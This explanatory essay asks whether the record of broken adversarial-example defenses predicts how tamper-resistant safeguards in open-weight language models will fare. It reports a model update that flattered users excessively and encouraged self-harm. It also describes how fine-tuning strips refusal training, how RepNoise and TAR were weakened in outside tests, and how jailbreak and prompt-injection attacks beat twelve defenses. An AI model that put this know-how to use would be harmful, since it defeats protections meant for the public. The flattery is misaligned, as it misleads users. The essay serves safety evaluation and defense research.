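# Does the Record of Broken Adversarial-Example Defenses Predict the Fate of Tamper-Resistant Model Weights?

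## The two defense problems and what a reference class is

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside an AI model withstands attempts to remove it by someone who has a copy of the model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers train many of these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and in recent years researchers have looked for ways to make that training hard to undo.

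An older line of research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts that no person would notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly now gives it a different label. Researchers published many defenses, and other researchers broke most of them, typically with an adaptive attack, which its designer tunes with knowledge of the defense. People who doubt that safeguards in open weights can last often cite this history. Whether they are right to do so depends on how closely the two problems resemble each other, and on what anyone can infer from past cases about a case of a new kind, which is a question in the philosophy of probability.

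### Weights, loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Researchers write the full list of weights as $\theta$. Someone who has $\theta$ and the program that runs it has the model.

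The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the output the trainer wanted, so a low loss means a good fit. For a classifier with input $x$ and correct label $y$, it is usually written $L(\theta, x, y)$. For a language model, the loss is an average over prompts and target responses, and it is low when the model gives the target text a high probability. The loss is calculated the same way whether the target text is a polite refusal or instructions for making a nerve agent.

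The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each number one might change, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, and repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The input is also a list of numbers, so anyone who has the model can compute $\nabla_x L$ just as easily and learn which small changes to a photograph will raise the loss fastest. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, is called a white-box attack.

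Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of data. Each update of the weights is one step, and researchers commonly state how much fine-tuning an attacker can do as a number of steps. Most people fine-tune a model to adapt it to a language or a trade. The same procedure trains a model to comply with harmful requests when the target responses are harmful.

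### The input attacker and the weight holder

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, may do and can spend. For altered inputs, a much-used one comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The weights stay fixed. The attacker takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model do as badly as possible:

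$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Under the norm that Mądry and colleagues chose, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the norm bound $\varepsilon$ caps what the attacker may do to each one. The cap is a stand-in for "still looks the same to a person". The defender's problem then wraps around the attacker's:

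$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The defender wants weights that keep the average loss low even when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Adversarial training tries to achieve this by training the model on attacked inputs. If this works, the model has input-space robustness, meaning it behaves correctly when an attacker controls the input but not the model.

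The formula is useful because if the inner maximum is small, no permitted change fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. But the defender has to find that maximum, and a defender who searches badly will also measure a low loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain a given attack has found the most damaging input.

Input attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to draw out an answer that the model would normally refuse. The attacker can often write any text, in which case no $\varepsilon$ limits the attack.

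Now suppose that the attacker is a weight holder, someone who has the weights and can run, train or edit the model without supervision. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a clean set-up. The defender releases weights $\theta_{\text{def}}$. The attacker sees them and controls everything about later training, including the data and the number of updates. There are two losses to watch. The harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is low when the model fits responses that fulfill harmful requests, and the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when the model does well on general tasks. The attacker wants both to be low. With thresholds $h$ and $c$ and a budget $B$, which an evaluator has to choose, the problem reads:

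$$\text{find } \theta' \text{ such that } \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \le h, \quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta') \le c, \quad \text{cost}(\theta_{\text{def}} \to \theta') \le B .$$

The recovery cost is the smallest $B$ for which a solution exists, which is what an attacker must spend to obtain a model that is harmful and still capable. A safeguard is tamper-resistant to the extent that it raises this cost. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "durable" in much the same sense, for a safeguard that weight changes cannot remove or can remove only with significantly more difficulty.

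| | Input attacker | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | the weights $\theta$ | nothing in the model |
| What the attacker chooses | a change $\delta$ to an input | new weights $\theta'$ |
| What limits the choice | $\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$ | the budget $B$ |
| What counts as success | a wrong or forbidden output | a model both harmful and capable |

The capability condition matters because a careless attacker can train a model until it answers every harmful question with confident nonsense. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard test suite for tampering, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model's general capabilities largely survive. In its main comparison, the score on a test of knowledge and reasoning may fall by at most 10 percent of its starting value. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa,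 Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's goal more loosely, as lowering a safety score within a compute limit. Anyone who counts broken safeguards should check which rule was used, since the looser one can only add to the failures counted in the same experiments.

A defense must also preserve the model's capabilities. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model highly tamper-resistant but useless.

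The weight holder needs the model to learn harmful behavior and keep its general abilities, so a defender can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen recent defenses into these two types. "Anchoring" defenses try to stop the model from learning the harmful behavior. "Self-destruction" defenses let it learn, but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process. Self-destruction has no obvious analogue for altered photographs, because the person who fools a classifier wants one wrong label and leaves the classifier unchanged.

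The budget needs a limit, because no safeguard could withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. Tamirisa and colleagues consider attackers who fine-tune for about 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training budget, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards from scratch. Qi and colleagues compare this to burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and doesn't cover longer attacks.

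### One move before release

In both formulas the defender goes first. Mądry and colleagues' defender chooses $\theta$, and the attacker then picks $\delta$ knowing $\theta$. Zloczower and colleagues stress the same order for weights, where the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then controls every update and when to stop. In practice, the two problems differ in that only the defender against adversarial examples can act again after the attacker does.

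A company that serves a closed model over the internet can usually withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls open release "one-directional" for this reason. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only where downstream developers adopt it, and an attacker who wants the harmful behavior will keep the old one.

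Companies also often run filters around a model to block dangerous questions and answers, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Hossain and colleagues conclude that only safeguards the developer trains in beforehand remain for open weights, because defenses that intervene during or after fine-tuning require a provider who controls the fine-tuning.

Tamper-resistant weights cannot be patched after release, but most of the input defenses in the old record were not patched either. Their inventors published them, and other people then took as long as they liked to attack them. The lack of patches therefore puts an open-weight model at a disadvantage compared with a closed commercial service, but much less of one compared with the defenses in the record. This makes it a weak reason to think the record understates the danger.

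Four main kinds of safeguard can travel inside the weights:

- Refusal training teaches a model, through examples or human feedback, to decline harmful requests.
- Unlearning is training that aims to remove a capability or knowledge that the model has already acquired.
- Training against simulated tampering runs mock attacks on the weights during training and adjusts the model so that those attacks gain little.
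- Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Refusal training and data filtering leave an attacker who has the weights with very different tasks. A model trained to refuse may still contain the knowledge needed to answer, so the attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the material was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to supply the knowledge. Hossain and colleagues call safeguards like data filtering "ignorance-based".

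### A comparison that the field drew itself

Training against simulated tampering comes directly from the work on adversarial examples. Tamirisa and colleagues say their method, TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), was inspired by adversarial training and by meta-learning, which trains a model with its response to further training in mind. Mazeika (2024), one of the paper's two senior authors, called the method "basically adversarial training, except the adversary can optimize the parameters instead of the inputs" in a talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

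The mathematics bears him out. With the notation slightly trimmed, TAR's defender solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

This formula replaces the altered input $x+\delta$ in Mądry and colleagues' loss with $\text{attack}(\theta)$, the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still holds after that attack. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model useful, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms.

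TAR's formula also replaces the older formula's maximum over every permitted change with an average over attacks from a training collection, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. A true maximum would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but an average over known attacks covers them only if resistance carries over, which has to be tested by experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore tested against up to 28 attackers, many of which were not used in training.

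Other researchers have treated the same similarity as a reason for suspicion. Zloczower and colleagues open with what they call a central lesson of adversarial-example research, that robustness against one fixed attack routinely disappears when the attacker changes the attack slightly. They also borrow one of that field's checks, running the attack longer to see whether it does better.

So researchers working on tamper resistance make the comparison themselves. Mazeika's group borrowed a method from adversarial-example research, hoping it would work on weights, and Zloczower's group took a warning from that research. But two defenses can share a design and still fail at different rates, and Mazeika gave a reason for caution in the same talk. He said the safeguards of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, are quite robust to input attacks, but a couple of steps of fine-tuning remove them.

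### The reference class problem

The natural way to estimate how likely a new tamper-resistant safeguard is to fail is to count how often similar past cases failed. Those past cases are the reference class. Their failure rate can serve as a prior, the probability one gives to an outcome before considering evidence specific to the case. But a new safeguard fits many possible reference classes, and their failure rates differ.

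Philosophers have known this difficulty since the nineteenth century. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give a precise version. A case $e$ belongs to two classes, $S_1$ and $S_2$, neither of which lies inside the other. The outcome $F$ has a different frequency in each:

$$\Pr[F \mid S_1] \neq \Pr[F \mid S_2].$$

Data can show the frequency in any large enough class but not the probability for $e$ alone, so there is no unique way to get from the class frequencies to a probability for $e$.

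Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only 10 have paid. The crowd includes 10 former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 0.99 if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 0.1 if he is treated as a former scout, and about 0.33 if he is treated as a Canadian.

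Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed that in such cases we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In his example, a doctor judging the chances of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis should look at other forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, rather than all forty-year-old men or everyone with tuberculosis. The rule makes sense because a narrower class can give more accurate predictions. Suppose an event happens in half the cases in a class. A gambler who always bets on the event wins half the bets. Now split the class into equal halves in which the event happens one quarter and three quarters of the time. A gambler who knows which half each case belongs to can bet against the event in the first half and on it in the second, and win three quarters of the bets.

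The difficulty is the requirement for "reliable statistics". Roth and Tolbert note that if past cases must be identical to the new one in every way, the class is empty. The narrowest class for Alfred, for example, contains only him. Loosening the criteria brings in more cases but makes them less alike, and there are many ways to loosen them.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also affects rivals to the frequency account of probability, at least those with enough content to guide anyone's expectations. In his view, then, replacing frequencies with reasonable degrees of belief does not help much.

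Overlapping classes can still be useful. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that one can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion even without statistics for the overlap. The rodeo is an unusually clear example if its figures are exact headcounts. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only candidate. Evidence about AI safeguards will never be that tidy, but the example shows that we can sometimes learn more about a case from two seemingly conflicting records together than from either alone.

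A new tamper-resistant safeguard belongs to at least three reference classes. It is a machine-learning defense that skilled attackers will study, a class with a long and mostly bad record. It is also a protection on an object in the attacker's own hands, like the copy protection on a disc. Finally, it is a safeguard against changes to weights, which is the closest match but has a short and recent record. Under Reichenbach's rule, we should use the closest match if its statistics are good enough. If they are not, we also have to decide how much to rely on the longer records.

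### Direction and weight

The differences between inputs and weights raise two separate questions. The first is about direction, or whether one should expect safeguards in weights to fail more or less often than input defenses did. The second is about strength of evidence, or how far the input record should move one's estimate at all. People who discuss this comparison tend to combine the two by asking whether the differences make the old record a "stronger" or a "weaker" prior.

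A record of past failures can be a better guide to a less similar case than to a more similar one. Suppose a rope has snapped in nine of ten tests under a load of 80 kilograms. Nobody has tested it under 120, but the old results are still strong evidence that it would snap, because a load that breaks a rope will also break it with 40 kilograms added. Now suppose a rope made of a new fiber is tested under the original 80 kilograms. This test looks more like the old ones, since the load is the same, but the new fiber might be stronger or weaker, and the old results are little help in predicting which.

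Some differences between the two defense problems change how often we should expect defenses to fail. Someone who holds the weights can run every white-box input attack on the downloaded model and can also alter the weights. Taken alone, this suggests that safeguards in weights will fail at least as often as input defenses. The capability condition points the other way, because an attacker who changes weights has to achieve more than one who needs a single wrong label. Data filtering is a different kind of defense because it works by keeping the model ignorant. The record of input defenses contains no such case, since nobody defends an image classifier against doctored photographs of cats by removing cats from its training data.

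## The published record of defenses against bounded input changes

Four retrospective studies are more useful as evidence than the many papers that report breaking a single defense. In each study, researchers attacked a whole batch of published defenses, which gives a count of survivors as well as failures. Three of the studies date from 2017 to 2020 and cover classifiers, nearly all for images. The fourth is from 2025 and covers language models.

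The usual measure for a classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to $\varepsilon$. If $f(x)$ is the label the model gives to $x$, then

$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; R_A .$$

Researchers cannot try every $\delta$, so they measure $R_A$, the accuracy that remains after a particular attack $A$. This accuracy is never below the true robust accuracy on the same inputs, so a weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is.

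Most of the figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker may change each one by at most about 3 percent of its range.

### Four batches of defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors, which try to flag an altered image instead of labeling it correctly. They attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed any, with full knowledge of how each worked. They measured the average distortion an attacker needed rather than setting a fixed $\varepsilon$. All ten detectors failed. By the paper's count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One detector had caught 99 percent of the altered images that simple attacks produced. Against a tailored attack, it raised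 the necessary distortion by 34 percent, and the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

That count slightly understates the strength of one detector, which randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. It made the attacker distort CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much, although people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken".

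Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, came closer to a census. They examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers who cannot see inside the model. Of the remaining nine, they broke six completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and one partially. The partially broken defense, which its inventors had tested on handwritten digits, kept 55 percent accuracy.

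In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses whose inventors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from three top conferences to see whether this testing had produced better defenses. All thirteen fell well below their claimed performance. Before publishing, they sent their findings to the inventors of each defense. One group did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

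In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) turned to language models, where no norm bound applies, and attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as an email. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90 percent against most of the twelve. Their two lowest rates were 71 percent, against a filter called PIGuard, and 76 percent, against MELON, a defense that relies on a secret test prompt. The rate against MELON rose to 95 percent once the attacker knew the design. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 human participants got past every defense they faced. On a subset of cases where both methods were tried, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of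 the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

Nine of those twelve defenses are prompts, filters or checks placed around the model, and a weight holder can leave them out. Only Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself, so only they resemble a safeguard built into the weights. They did no better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 100 percent of attempts against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. These attacks all worked through the input, so they show that training a defense into a model did not make it harder to bypass with prompts. They did not test how hard such a defense is to remove by further training.

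### Why the claims were too high

Whether this record helps predict the fate of tamper-resistant weights depends on why the defenses failed. The main causes were weak evaluation, masked gradients, and no robustness to begin with. Many defenses had more than one of these problems.

Weak evaluation means that the inventors attacked their own defense badly. Sometimes they stopped too soon. The inventors of one randomized defense in the 2018 batch tested it with a single-step attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero. Sometimes the attack code was flawed. The inventors of one of the thirteen defenses from 2020 wrote their own version of a standard attack but left out an operation that keeps its steps at a useful size, so the attack barely changed the input when the model was confident. For language models, the typical fault is replaying a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts.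 Nasr and colleagues judge testing in this area to be worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

Masked gradients are a subtler problem. A white-box attack normally follows the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find a damaging change to the input. If a defense makes that gradient useless, the attack fails even though the damaging change still exists. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense necessarily has this effect, and seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on it. A defense can round the input, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. It can add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is misleading on the next. It can also pass the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

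Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Moving the pixel from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the computed slope is zero. The inventors reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to estimate the slope, and accuracy fell to zero. The inventors also reported 80 percent accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. That fell to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the inventors had trained the model only against their own weak attack.

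In 2018, Athalye and colleagues published several signs that a defense masks gradients. A one-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps. An attacker who can't see inside the model may do better than one who can. Random guessing may find damaging changes that the gradient missed. An attack may also fail even with no limit on how much it can change the picture, when it should always succeed because it could replace a cat with a dog. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined k-Winners Take All, a defense designed to destroy the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 50 percent, which a better attack reduced to 0.16 percent.

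Other defenses provided no robustness. One of the ten detectors from 2017 relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each digit, which is pure black in natural images but has faint marks after the usual attacks. The detector had picked up a quirk of the data set, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border, the difference disappeared. Another defense, from the 2020 batch, compresses each image to remove changes to a few pixels. Attackers needed to change about 15 pixels to fool the model, the same as with no defense. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that combined detectors were not significantly harder to fool than their individual parts.

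These causes do not apply equally to weights. Weak evaluation comes from how researchers test their own inventions, and there is no reason to think that people who work on weights avoid it. Masked gradients could also recur. Fine-tuning follows $\nabla_\theta L$ instead of $\nabla_x L$, and some of the anchoring defenses in Zloczower and colleagues' survey try to weaken $\nabla_\theta L$ when the training data are harmful. The lack of any underlying robustness transfers least, because it is a finding about how classifiers respond to small changes in pixels or sound. It gives no direct reason to think that a language model's safeguards must be easy to train away. The old record is therefore a good reason to doubt the published numbers for tamper-resistant weights, but a weaker reason to conclude that the problem has no solution.

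### Doubling the iterations

Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected simple tests for catching a weak evaluation. Most attacks improve a candidate change to the input over many iterations, and one of the tests checks whether the attack ran for enough of them. If doubling the number of iterations clearly raises the attack's success rate, the search was still making progress when the tester stopped it, and the reported robustness is too high. The tester should keep going until doubling the iterations makes no difference. Carlini and colleagues add that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

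Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen defenses from 2020, trains several models to make different mistakes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48 percent in the original evaluation, which used attacks of only 10 iterations at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, and accuracy fell to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 iterations and 10 percent with 250. More iterations changed nothing, so the attack passed the check. But three repetitions from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to zero. The check can therefore prove that an evaluation was too weak, but not that it was strong enough, because other attacks may still succeed after more iterations stop helping.

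Zloczower and colleagues apply the same check to fine-tuning, with training steps in place of iterations, but the result means something different. In the image setting, the threat model limits only $\varepsilon$, not computing time, so a defense that holds for 100 iterations and fails at 1,000 was never robust in the sense its inventors claimed. For a weight holder, training steps are part of the budget $B$, so a developer who claims resistance to 1,000 steps is still right if the safeguard fails only at 2,000. The check then shows how many steps the safeguard can withstand, which matters a good deal for weights that stay in circulation for years.

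### What held

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses and could not push accuracy below the claimed level for two of them, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. A standard network gets 95 percent on unaltered pictures and roughly zero under the same attack. The other defense kept only about 15 percent at half that $\varepsilon$, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70 percent. Its claims held because its inventors had attacked it properly and claimed very little robustness.

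Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly against new ones, for both image and language models. Adversarial training has worked when each stage includes a new search for the change that most damages the current model. Even then, the resulting robustness covers only the kind of change that the search explored. A model trained against small changes to every pixel gets limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured in another way. TAR uses the more successful method, since it runs its simulated attacks on the current weights throughout training, but it has the same limitation.

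The other approach that has held up is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a certain size. Athalye and colleagues deliberately excluded defenses with such proofs, so the record of failures doesn't cover them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every image classifier with the same set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack. A large earlier study had found that AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original papers for almost every defense tested. The leaderboard covered more than 120 models and shifted attention from whether a defense is broken to how robust it is.

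It is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds ordinary models for comparison. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The newest robust models have narrowed the gap, but it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10. Some researchers have derived this trade-off from theory, while others argue that better training can remove it. Years of work on this precisely defined problem have produced partial robustness.

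### Who was in the sample, and what counted as broken

There are several reasons to be careful about inferring a failure rate close to 100 percent from counts of 10 out of 10, 7 out of 9, 13 out of 13 and 12 out of 12.

None of these batches was a random sample, but those from 2017 and 2018 come closest to being fair because a simple rule determined which defenses were included. For 2020, Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, and kept only one of any two they expected to fail in the same situations. They say they reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not discard any that survived. They included one because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right", and had expected it to withstand their attacks. Nasr and colleagues also aimed for variety, and used whichever attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defense.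 That is a sensible way to find out whether a defense can be broken, but it makes the success rates hard to compare.

The same few people did much of the work, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies. The record therefore shows what some of the most experienced attackers in the field can do, which is the right standard for a safeguard that has to withstand everyone. It is weaker evidence of how an average attacker would fare.

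Publication also biases the record. Researchers who fail to break a defense have little to publish, because their attack might just have been poor. As Athalye and colleagues note, breaking a defense takes one successful attack, while defending it means showing that no attack can succeed. A tally of papers that each break a single defense would miss the defenses that survived. The retrospective studies suffer less from this, and the 2018 study did report its two survivors. Defenders add another bias, because they don't usually publish a defense that they break in their own tests. The published defenses are those that looked good under their inventors' attacks, in some cases only because those attacks were weak. Such a sample will contain many inflated claims even if the average idea in the field is sound.

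Then there is the word "broken". In the 2020 study it meant that accuracy fell substantially below the inventors' claim, which could leave a lot or nothing. Tramèr and colleagues give these results for six of the defenses on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
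| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept a good deal of accuracy, but all three build on adversarial training, which seems to account for most of it. The model underneath Mixup Inference scores 42.5 percent without the defense. ME-Net scores lower than adversarial training alone, which gets over 40 percent, and the asymmetrical method also scores lower than ordinary adversarial training. Most of the batch would therefore still fail under a stricter definition, which counts a defense as failed if it adds nothing to what was already available. ME-Net is a partial exception, because its version without adversarial training kept about 15 percent, and Tramèr and colleagues found that its training method had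 given the underlying network some real robustness.

The four studies also deliberately take almost no account of the resources an attack requires. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plentiful computing power, and say that a defense that falls to a cluster of processors in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that good encryption is. That standard is reasonable when the attacker needs only one wrong label. Tamper resistance, though, is a claim about the resources needed for recovery. A safeguard that multiplied them a hundredfold could be well worth having, but would count as broken under the rules of these studies.

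## The published record of safeguards against changed weights

Researchers who test safeguards against changed weights usually measure the attacker's effort in fine-tuning steps or training examples. Their record is short, since the oldest of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues survey dates from 2023 and most are from 2025 or 2026. Outside researchers have examined two early ones, RepNoise and TAR, most closely, partly because their inventors stated clearly which attacks the defenses were meant to withstand.

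### How RepNoise and TAR work

Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers called activations and passes them on, and the last layer uses them to predict the next word. There is evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the activations for harmful text largely intact and only steers the output away from them. This would explain why a little fine-tuning brings the harmful answers back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, therefore tried to scramble the activations themselves. Their method, RepNoise, minimizes

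$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} .$$

The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the loss on harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The term $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

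The noise term relies on a result from information theory. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activations it produces and $Y$ the model's output. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$, so

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Z$ is pure noise, the right-hand side is zero and the output cannot depend on what the text said. Using a simplified model of training, Rosati and colleagues also argue that the less information $Z$ carries, the less likely an attacker is to reach harmful weights in a given number of steps. But the inequality describes the weights at release. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes $Z$, and only an experiment can show how quickly the information comes back.

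Rosati and colleagues ran that experiment on a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama-2 family. They fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update), and scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The ordinary model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score after the attack never exceeded 0.13. When they removed the noise term from RepNoise, the score reached 0.77, so the protection seemed to come from the noise. They claimed this protection only for the kind of harmful material they had used to build the defense, and conceded that a high enough learning rate still defeats it.

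In TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues first apply a safeguard that, much like RepNoise, maps the activations for hazardous text onto random vectors. They then train the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks, each consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous material.

How well a safeguard resists attack depends heavily on how its training measures whether it has survived one. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the simulated attacker, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps but soon fell again. They then switched to rewarding entropy, which is highest when the attacked model gives every possible next word the same probability. With this change, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of its 64 steps.

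"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Guessing gives 25 percent. The ordinary model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 70.5 percent on the biosecurity questions. With TAR it scored 28.1 percent, and after fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.2 percent. Four other methods averaged between 61 and 66 percent after the same attacks. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

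In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove these safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the latest version, from February 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and their attacks run for 500 steps by default. They note that TAR's protection varies against some learning rates and against forms of fine-tuning that train only a small part of the model. In the acknowledgments, they thank several researchers who worked on the main outside test of TAR for useful discussions, and those discussions may explain the more modest claim.

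### The same attacks, five times each

Qi and colleagues ran that outside test, starting from the inventors' own attacks, code and published models. For RepNoise, the original program presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples, and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range they observed, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the defense. When they replaced the original training program with a widely used one, the attack succeeded more consistently.

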